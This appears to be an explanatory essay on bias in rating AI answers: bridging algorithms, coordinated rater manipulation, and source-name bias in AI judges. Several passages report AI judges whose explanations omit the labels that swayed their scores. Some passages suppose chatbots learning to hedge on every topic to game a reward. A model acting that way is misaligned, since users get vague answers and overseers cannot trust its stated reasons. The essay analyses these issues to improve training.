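By January 2025, contributors had written 1.85 million notes, according to Selvam and colleagues. Of these, 7.9% had the status "helpful", 4.0% had the status "not helpful", and 88.1% still needed more ratings. Some of the notes that needed more ratings had support from only one side, and others had too few raters to judge.

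Notes that do pass can arrive late. A public comment published by the Oversight Board (2025), which reviews Meta's content decisions, reported a median delay of more than 15 hours. The comment also described a paradox in which controversial content most needs a correction but is least likely to get the agreement required to publish one.

A developer can wait for ratings before training, so a shortage of agreement matters more than delay. Solovev and Pröllochs found that notes on political posts got slightly fewer helpful votes than other notes. If answers on gun laws rarely win both sides' approval, a reward model will have few good examples to learn from on the questions where partisan ratings cause trouble.

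### Coordinated raters

Bridging is harder to manipulate than a simple majority vote, because a crowd of like-minded people adds little to a note's intercept. But a coordinated group could still manipulate it by imitating agreement between people who seem to disagree. Selvam and colleagues found that, among notes with below-median scores and at least 10 ratings, up to 10.7% could have crossed the threshold with fewer than 10 coordinated ratings.

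They tested only the system's core matrix factorization, without X's other protections, such as a check for groups of accounts that rate the same notes together. X has since added countermeasures. Several of the researchers work on Community Notes, so they know the system in detail but also have a stake in its reputation.

Groups can also try to suppress notes. According to the Columbia Journalism Review, a Telegram channel asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to rate a particular note as unhelpful. The note had become public about three hours after it was written and lost its status about a day later. Researchers at the Tow Center found at least 20 similar appeals from that channel and another. Notes also lose their status for ordinary reasons, so this doesn't prove that the subscribers caused the change.

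Ordinary partisanship makes such attacks easier. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) reports that raters' bias toward their own group and their bias against the other group both weaken the algorithm's resistance to bad raters, and that a group whose notes are attacked gets fewer notes published. The study recommends encouraging people to rate all types of note.

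As Allen and colleagues point out, developers who hire raters are better protected, because outsiders can't flood a system when the developers invite the raters and choose what they see. A public site such as Search Arena, where anyone can vote, is more exposed.

### Blind spots and one-sided truths

A bridging algorithm counts a mistake that both sides share as agreement. If most Democrats and Republicans believe the same misconception, an answer that repeats it will get a high intercept and an answer that corrects it will get a low one.

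X's algorithm uses only one factor per person, so it can also miss disagreements that don't follow that factor. Suppose a note makes a false claim about a religious minority, whose members make up 20% of the raters in each party. If 10% of the minority and 90% of the other raters approve of the note, its approval is 74% in both parties. Because the parties agree, the note's factor is zero, and with μ at 0.15 its intercept is 0.59, well above the threshold. Allen and colleagues warn that with ordinary averages, too, a majority could certify untruths over the objections of a marginalized group.

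X partly deals with this by running separate models for different regions and topics, so someone can be on one side of a dispute about one topic and in the middle on another. The main model fits the formula twice, and before the second fit it drops raters who haven't shown they can identify notes with broad appeal. The topic models have fewer ratings to work with, so they skip that step because it would leave them with too little data.

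The hardest case is a true claim that only one side accepts. Suppose background checks do reduce gun deaths, and a note saying so wins approval from 90% of Democrats and 10% of Republicans. Its intercept is 0.35, as in the first example. A note that falsely denies the effect and wins approval from 10% of Democrats and 90% of Republicans also gets 0.35, because the formula measures agreement, not accuracy.

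For Community Notes, the harm is that a true correction stays hidden. Training a chatbot on the same scores could do more harm. An answer saying that "experts continue to debate gun laws" might get 60% approval from each side and outscore the true answer, so the chatbot would learn to be vague about findings that one party dislikes.

Supporters of bridging can reply that true claims often fail to win support from both parties because of their wording. Wojcik and colleagues wanted notes that were accurate and likely to persuade people who weren't already inclined to agree, and the notes they selected improved readers' understanding. A Republican might accept the finding on background checks from an answer that describes the evidence without attacking gun owners. But bridging doesn't help when one side rejects a fact however politely an answer puts it. A developer could use bridging only for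 questions of value, such as how to weigh gun rights against safety, and have raters check facts separately against the cited pages.

### Training a chatbot on bridging scores

The note formula can be adapted to comparisons between two answers. In the Bradley–Terry model, the difference between their scores would become:

d = (i₁ − i₂) + f_u × (f₁ − f₂)

Here i₁ and i₂ are the answers' intercepts, f₁ and f₂ are their factors, and f_u is the rater's factor. The developer would fit all of these to the raters' choices but train the chatbot to raise only the intercept. The factors serve the same purpose as the party term in the proposed experiment on CNN and Fox citations, but raters don't have to state their party.

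In the earlier 70-30 example, each rater added 0.4 to the answer that cited their side's outlet, and ordinary training could lead the chatbot to cite outlet A 83% of the time. With rater factors of +0.5 and −0.5, the new formula fits every choice with a factor difference of 0.8 and an intercept difference of zero, so the chatbot would keep citing each outlet half the time.

The model wouldn't remove every partisan bonus. If side A's raters preferred their outlet more strongly than side B's raters preferred theirs, and the model placed the two sides equally far from the middle, the intercept would still favor outlet A, as a balanced pool does.

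The formula also needs several people to rate each item and each person to rate several items. In Birdwatch's first 45 weeks, 7,544 people cast about 160,000 ratings on 15,368 notes, or about 10 ratings per note and 21 per person. On Search Arena, the person who asks a question casts the only vote on that pair of answers, so there is no way to tell from the vote whether the answer was good or the voter was partisan. A developer could instead hire raters to judge the same answers and give each rater enough comparisons to estimate that rater's factor.

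Stray and colleagues have released PARETO, a dataset that comes closer to what such training needs. It contains 208,152 ratings of 1,600 AI answers, along with each participant's own position on the issue. Participants answered seven questions about each answer they rated, so each answer had about 19 readers, or roughly nine on each side. Nine people are too few to measure one answer's approval precisely, but a reward model that reads the text could still learn from all 1,600 answers what each side tends to like.

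The data covers answers in general and doesn't vary the sources they cite, so a reward model trained on it would learn little about outlets. It also isn't clear how much training would improve on simple instructions. The balanced answers that most often reached maximum equal approval came from a chatbot that was told to present both sides, with no new training.

### A separate model for each group

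A developer who knows the raters' politics could skip the factors and train one reward model on Democrats' choices and another on Republicans'. Each model would predict how that party's raters would judge an answer, and the developer would then choose a rule for combining the two predictions.

Averaging the two sides' scores with equal weight works like using a politically balanced panel. Taking the lower of the two scores would favor an answer that 60% of each side approves over one approved by 90% of one side and 40% of the other, but it lets the less satisfied side veto an answer. Stray and colleagues allow several such rules and found that they gave similar results on their data, probably because the balanced answers did well under most of them.

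The lower score is also sensitive to noise. Suppose 60% of people on each side would approve of an answer, and nine from each side rate it. By chance, one side's raters will usually approve less than the other's, and the lower of the two results will average about 51%. This penalty nearly disappears when an answer has many ratings, so the rule would favor answers that more people had rated.

Splitting the raters leaves less data for each model, and the available data is often unsuitable. Stray and colleagues considered two datasets designed to capture differences between groups, Community Alignment and PRISM. They rejected Community Alignment because it has no political prompts. In PRISM, participants wrote their own prompts, so opposing sides never rated the same answers, and the dataset doesn't record participants' positions on the issues.

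Party may be the wrong way to split the raters. Ratings from a Republican who supports background checks would train the Republican model to give high scores to answers that most Republicans dislike, and someone who belongs to neither party would have no model. Stray and colleagues instead grouped people by their answer to one question about each issue, which is more precise but requires a new question for every topic.

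A chatbot trained on ratings from a balanced pool can still learn to cite whichever outlets the user's side likes. Separate models for each side could also fix this problem. If both models score every answer, regardless of who asked, matching the outlet to the user no longer earns a higher reward. This works only if raters from both sides have judged the same prompts. The two models could instead make the problem worse if a company that wanted to please its users guessed each person's politics from the prompt and trained on that side's score alone.

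## Whether AI judges avoid the problem

Finding raters from both sides of every contested question is slow and expensive. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026), a study of citations in AI research reports, describes AI judges as an alternative to costly human annotation. It also lists their known biases, such as favoring longer answers, answers in certain positions, and their own writing.

An AI judge belongs to no party, but it could still learn to prefer some news outlets over others, either from its training text, which includes what people wrote about CNN and Fox News, or from the human ratings that developers often use in training too.

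Researchers can test this more easily on models than on people. A person who sees one article under two publishers' names will notice, but a model that gets each version in a separate request has no memory of the first.

### News stories under swapped names

Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, tested 12 models from six providers, including OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Mini, Microsoft's Phi-4 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5. They had ChatGPT write pairs of stories that reported the same event in different words, put a different outlet's name on each, and asked the models which story had higher journalistic standards. If the names made no difference, each outlet would win about half its comparisons.

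The larger models clearly favored some outlets over others, and their rankings were similar. The smaller Llama and Qwen models treated the outlets almost equally. The form of an outlet's name could also matter. GPT-4.1 Nano preferred Associated Press Fact Check 80% of the time when it saw the full name, but only 53% of the time when it saw the account name @apfactcheck.

A second experiment used real articles about 3,855 events from AllSides, a website that presents left, center and right coverage of the same news. For each event, a model chose one of three articles. Khan and colleagues hid the outlets' names, showed them, showed them with an instruction not to favor any source, or swapped them between articles.

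Most models preferred left-leaning and centrist outlets. They still tended to select a right-leaning article when it carried the name of one of these outlets, so their choices followed the name more than the content. The models were already skewed against right-leaning articles, and the outlet names increased that skew. The smaller models again showed little preference.

Khan and colleagues suggest that larger models absorb more of the patterns in their training text. If so, the most capable judges may have the strongest preferences. However, the ten open models in the study had at most 14.7 billion parameters, which is small by 2026 standards. Later training also matters. DeepSeek's and Meta's versions of a Llama model started from the same base model but had very different preferences.

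These preferences aren't necessarily errors, since an outlet's record is evidence about its standards. Khan and colleagues take no position on whether the preferences are desirable. The bigger difference from human raters is that the models mostly lean the same way.

### When labels matter less

On a different task, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026), in *Label Over Logic?*, found that source labels changed models' ratings much less than people's. They asked 505 Americans to rate the logic of comments on news stories from 1 to 5. Half the comments contained a fallacy, such as defending a practice only because it is traditional. Each group saw the comments credited to a human, an AI, a human with AI assistance or an AI with human assistance, or saw them with no author given. GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated the same comments under the same labels.

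People rated fallacious comments 2.40 on average without a label and 3.35 when a label said a human wrote them. They rated sound comments about 3.84 whatever the label, so the human label shrank the gap between good and bad reasoning from about 1.4 points to 0.5. The models' ratings barely changed with the label. The interaction between label and fallacy had an effect size of 0.44 for people and below 0.01 for models.

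The models were steady, but all three separated sound comments from fallacious ones less sharply than people who saw no label. Gemini rated sound comments 1.24 points higher than fallacious ones, GPT-5.2 0.70 points higher and Claude 0.66.

The result is compatible with Khan and colleagues' findings. A judge can spot a fallacy by reading the text but often can't tell from the text whether a news story is accurate, so the source's name is more useful for judging news. Nahar and colleagues also chose fairly neutral topics and labeled texts by kind of author instead of by publisher.

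On politically sensitive topics, source labels can strongly affect models' ratings. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) had four models write 4,800 statements on 24 topics. Each model then rated its agreement with every statement under ten attributions, for 192,000 ratings. When no source was given, average agreement was above 90% regardless of which model wrote or rated the statements.

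Attributing the statements to "a person from China" lowered agreement in all four models. On international politics, agreement fell by about 24 points for DeepSeek's model, 14 for xAI's Grok 2 and 3 for OpenAI's o3-mini, compared with no source. Mistral's drop of 5 points was not statistically significant. DeepSeek's model gave one statement supporting Taiwan's independence 85% agreement when it came from "a person" and 0% when it came from "a person from China". Its explanation was that a Chinese person would be expected to support the One-China principle. The source here is a nationality rather than a publisher, but the example shows how a model can use a source's assumed politics when rating a statement.

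*The Silent Judge* (2025) and *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) report that AI judges favor answers labeled as human over those labeled as AI, and favor both over answers of unknown origin. Answers labeled as coming from experts ranked highest where the studies included them. The judges almost never mention the labels when they explain their verdicts, so reading their explanations is a poor way to find these effects.

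### How models rate outlets

Researchers can also ask models directly how credible an outlet is, as Yang and Menczer (2023) did in *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings*. In the paper's later version, they gave nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta only the web addresses of 7,523 news sites and asked for ratings from 0 to 1. On the sites that all nine rated, the models' ratings correlated with each other at 0.79 on average, but with human experts' ratings at only 0.50.

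In Pennycook and Rand's study, the balanced panels' ratings correlated at 0.90 with those of fact-checkers, but the panels rated only 60 outlets. The models had a harder list of thousands of sites, many of them obscure. Some of their errors came from confusing one organization with another. Five of the nine models mistook aldf.com, the website of the American Lyme Disease Foundation, for that of the Animal Legal Defense Fund.

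Yang and Menczer then compared the models' ratings with the experts' on 2,683 sites with a known political lean. Seven of the nine models rated left-leaning sites higher, relative to the experts, than right-leaning ones. Telling the models "You identify as a Republican" made all nine favor right-leaning sites, and giving them a Democratic identity made eight favor left-leaning ones. When a model judges answers for training, a prompt that reveals the user's politics might shift its ratings in the same way.

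In *Decoding AI Judgment* (2025), Loru, Nudo and colleagues gave three models the homepage text of 2,302 outlets and compared the models' verdicts with ratings from NewsGuard, a company whose staff assess news sites. The models caught 85% to 97% of the outlets that NewsGuard considered unreliable, but they mislabeled reliable outlets as unreliable much more often when those outlets were right-leaning.

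Part of the lean may come from agreeing with experts instead of from party loyalty. Wenzel Neves, Jakob and Schmitt (2026), in *News Credibility Assessment by LLMs and Humans*, compared three models' credibility ratings of 27 American outlets with those of Media Bias/Fact Check and with the public's trust in a YouGov survey. The table gives the correlations:

| Ratings by | Media Bias/Fact Check | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
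|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.08 | −0.04 |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.81 | 0.36 | −0.05 | −0.24 |
| GPT-oss | 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.14 | −0.01 |
| Media Bias/Fact Check | – | 0.72 | 0.77 | −0.47 |

The models' ratings agreed with the experts' far more than with those of either party. The experts agreed with Democrats and Independents but not with Republicans, so a model that copied the experts would agree more with Democrats than with Republicans even if it did not favor Democrats. Some copying is likely, since explanations from two of the three models occasionally mentioned Media Bias/Fact Check.

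Copying expert ratings can't explain all of the lean, because Yang and Menczer, and Loru and colleagues, compared models with experts and found that the models' errors were harsher on the right. But the three studies used different outlets, models and rating services, so we can't say how much of the lean comes from copying.

### How a judge's preference enters training

Developers can train a reward model on a judge's choices, as they do with raters' choices, or use the judge's scores directly as the reward. Either way, optimization can amplify a small preference of the judge's.

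Suppose an AI judge adds 0.1 to the score of any answer that cites outlet A. When two answers are otherwise equal, it picks outlet A's 52.5% of the time, which a developer could easily miss. With a weight of 10 on the reward, as in the earlier worked example, training would raise outlet A's share of citations from 50% to

e^(10 × 0.1) / (e^(10 × 0.1) + 1) = 2.72 / 3.72 ≈ 73%

The human raters in that example had preferences four times as strong (0.4), but these canceled out because the pool was balanced, which can't happen with a single judge.

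Using several models helps only if they differ. When judges are equally accurate, there is a formula for how well their average matches the experts:

correlation of the average = r × √n / √(1 + (n − 1) × s)

Here n is the number of judges, r is each judge's correlation with the experts, and s is the judges' correlation with each other. With Yang and Menczer's figures, the average of nine models would correlate with the experts at about 0.55, compared with 0.50 for one model. Adding more models of the same kind could never raise this above 0.50 / √0.79 ≈ 0.56. The average of a large crowd of people could reach 0.67, even if each person's correlation with the experts were only 0.30, provided their correlation with each other were 0.20.

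Yang and Menczer tried to create disagreement within one model by having it rate outlets as a Democrat and as a Republican, then averaging the ratings. The average was usually more accurate than either role alone, but averaging all three roles, with an Independent included, was barely more accurate than using the Independent alone. Assigning a model a Republican role changes how it weighs its information about an outlet, but doesn't give it information it lacks.

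One advantage of a uniform judge is that its bias is easier to detect. If the judge favors outlet A for every user, a count of citations will show it, whereas a preference that varies with the user's politics can stay hidden.

### Hiding and swapping names before judging

In Khan and colleagues' test, simply telling AI judges not to favor any source did little, and sometimes increased their preference for left-leaning and centrist articles. But models did follow instructions about what to look for. When asked to choose a seller on Amazon, GPT-4.1 Nano picked the cheapest offer 48.4% of the time without guidance and 70% when told to prioritize price. Developers would probably do better to ask the judge whether the cited page supports the claim than to tell it to ignore the publisher. Human readers likewise benefited more from a specific question than from a request to be unbiased.

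An AI judge that can check the facts won't necessarily rely on them. In an example from *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), an AI judge confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had moved correctly to a new system. It still failed the work, scoring it 0.70 instead of 0.99, because a false note credited to an expert said there was a problem.

Hiding outlets' names removes that cue. If the judge is a model, the developer also has to remove web addresses and social media accounts, since Khan and colleagues found that many models rank an outlet similarly whether they are given its name or its web address. Hiding the source does not correct any skew in how the judge evaluates the content.

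Alternatively, the developer can have the judge score each answer twice, the second time with the source's name swapped for another. If an answer gets 7 out of 10 when it cites CNN and 6 when it cites Fox News, its final score is the average, 6.5. The one-point difference measures how much the name mattered, so the developer can send answers with large differences to human raters. This doubles the cost of judging.

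Measuring the average bias once and subtracting it would take less work but be less reliable, because the bias can vary from text to text. *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026) tested how labels crediting rival companies' AI models changed judges' scores for the same text. Claude scored texts 0.28 higher on average when they carried rivals' labels, but 0.77 higher for one text about chess. These figures are rough because the test used only four texts, but a follow-up with more texts also found that the effect of labels varied by text.

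Hiding or swapping source names removes information about reliability for AI judges, as it does for human raters, so a developer would still need another way to screen out fabricated sites.

### Reliability ratings from outside

Yang and Menczer suggest giving models credibility ratings along with the content they judge. NewsGuard's ratings run from 0 to 100 and, according to DeVerna and colleagues, come from professional journalists. The developer could use them to exclude the lowest-rated sites, or give the judge the scores in place of the outlets' names.

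An AI judge that used NewsGuard's scores could correct some of the models' lean, because the models in Loru and colleagues' study rejected many right-leaning outlets that NewsGuard considered reliable.

The neutrality of such ratings is disputed. The negative correlation between expert ratings and Republicans' trust could mean that Republicans misjudge which outlets are reliable, or that the experts apply standards that suit outlets Democrats like. *LLMs left, right, and center* (2024), which tested GPT-4's ability to label outlets' politics, acknowledges that these labels are partly subjective.

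Agreement between rating services doesn't settle the dispute either. Yang and Menczer's expert scores combine six sources, including NewsGuard and Media Bias/Fact Check, that are highly consistent with each other. This consistency is good evidence that the ratings aren't arbitrary, but services that share a bias would also agree.

The dispute matters less for outlets with very high or very low credibility. The models Loru and colleagues tested matched Media Bias/Fact Check on more than 90% of the outlets it rated high or low. Of the medium-credibility outlets, GPT-4o mini called 75% unreliable and Gemini 1.5 Flash called about half unreliable. Outside ratings are therefore most useful for screening out the worst sites. But the combined list covers only 11,520 websites, so many pages that a chatbot finds would have no rating.

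### Training for consistency

Consistency training targets the chatbot directly, by rewarding it for treating the two sides alike. Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, developed a version called Political Consistency Training. They gave models matching requests about opposing subjects, such as gun control and Second Amendment rights, and measured two things:

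- Sentiment consistency is how similar the tone and framing of the two answers are.
- Helpfulness consistency is how fully the model answers requests on both sides.

A model can score well on consistent framing alone by hedging on every topic, which makes its answers useless, or on helpfulness alone by adopting whatever slant the user asks for, which makes them one-sided.

The training therefore rewards both. For framing, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer on each topic. It then placed each of the chatbot's answers between those two on a scale from 1 to 5, with a 3 earning the highest reward. The researchers multiplied this reward by a helpfulness reward, so a balanced but evasive answer earned little. They used roughly 500 prompts for each goal.

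Training raised the sentiment consistency of Qwen3-14B, a small open model, from 20.9% to 61.5%, and its helpfulness consistency from 51.6% to 95.1%. The best of the frontier models tested, Grok 4.1 Fast, scored 47.4% and 87.6%. Phan and colleagues used a different judge, GPT-5.5, to measure the results, and found that other judges ranked the models in the same order. This makes it unlikely that the model only learned to write answers that Gemini rates highly. But the judges could still share a political lean, which could affect where they place the midpoint between left and right.

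The method doesn't target which sources a chatbot cites. Developers could extend it by giving the chatbot the same evidence under CNN's name and under Fox's, and rewarding it for treating both versions the same way. This test wouldn't catch slanted searches, so they would also have to compare the chatbot's searches on matched questions.
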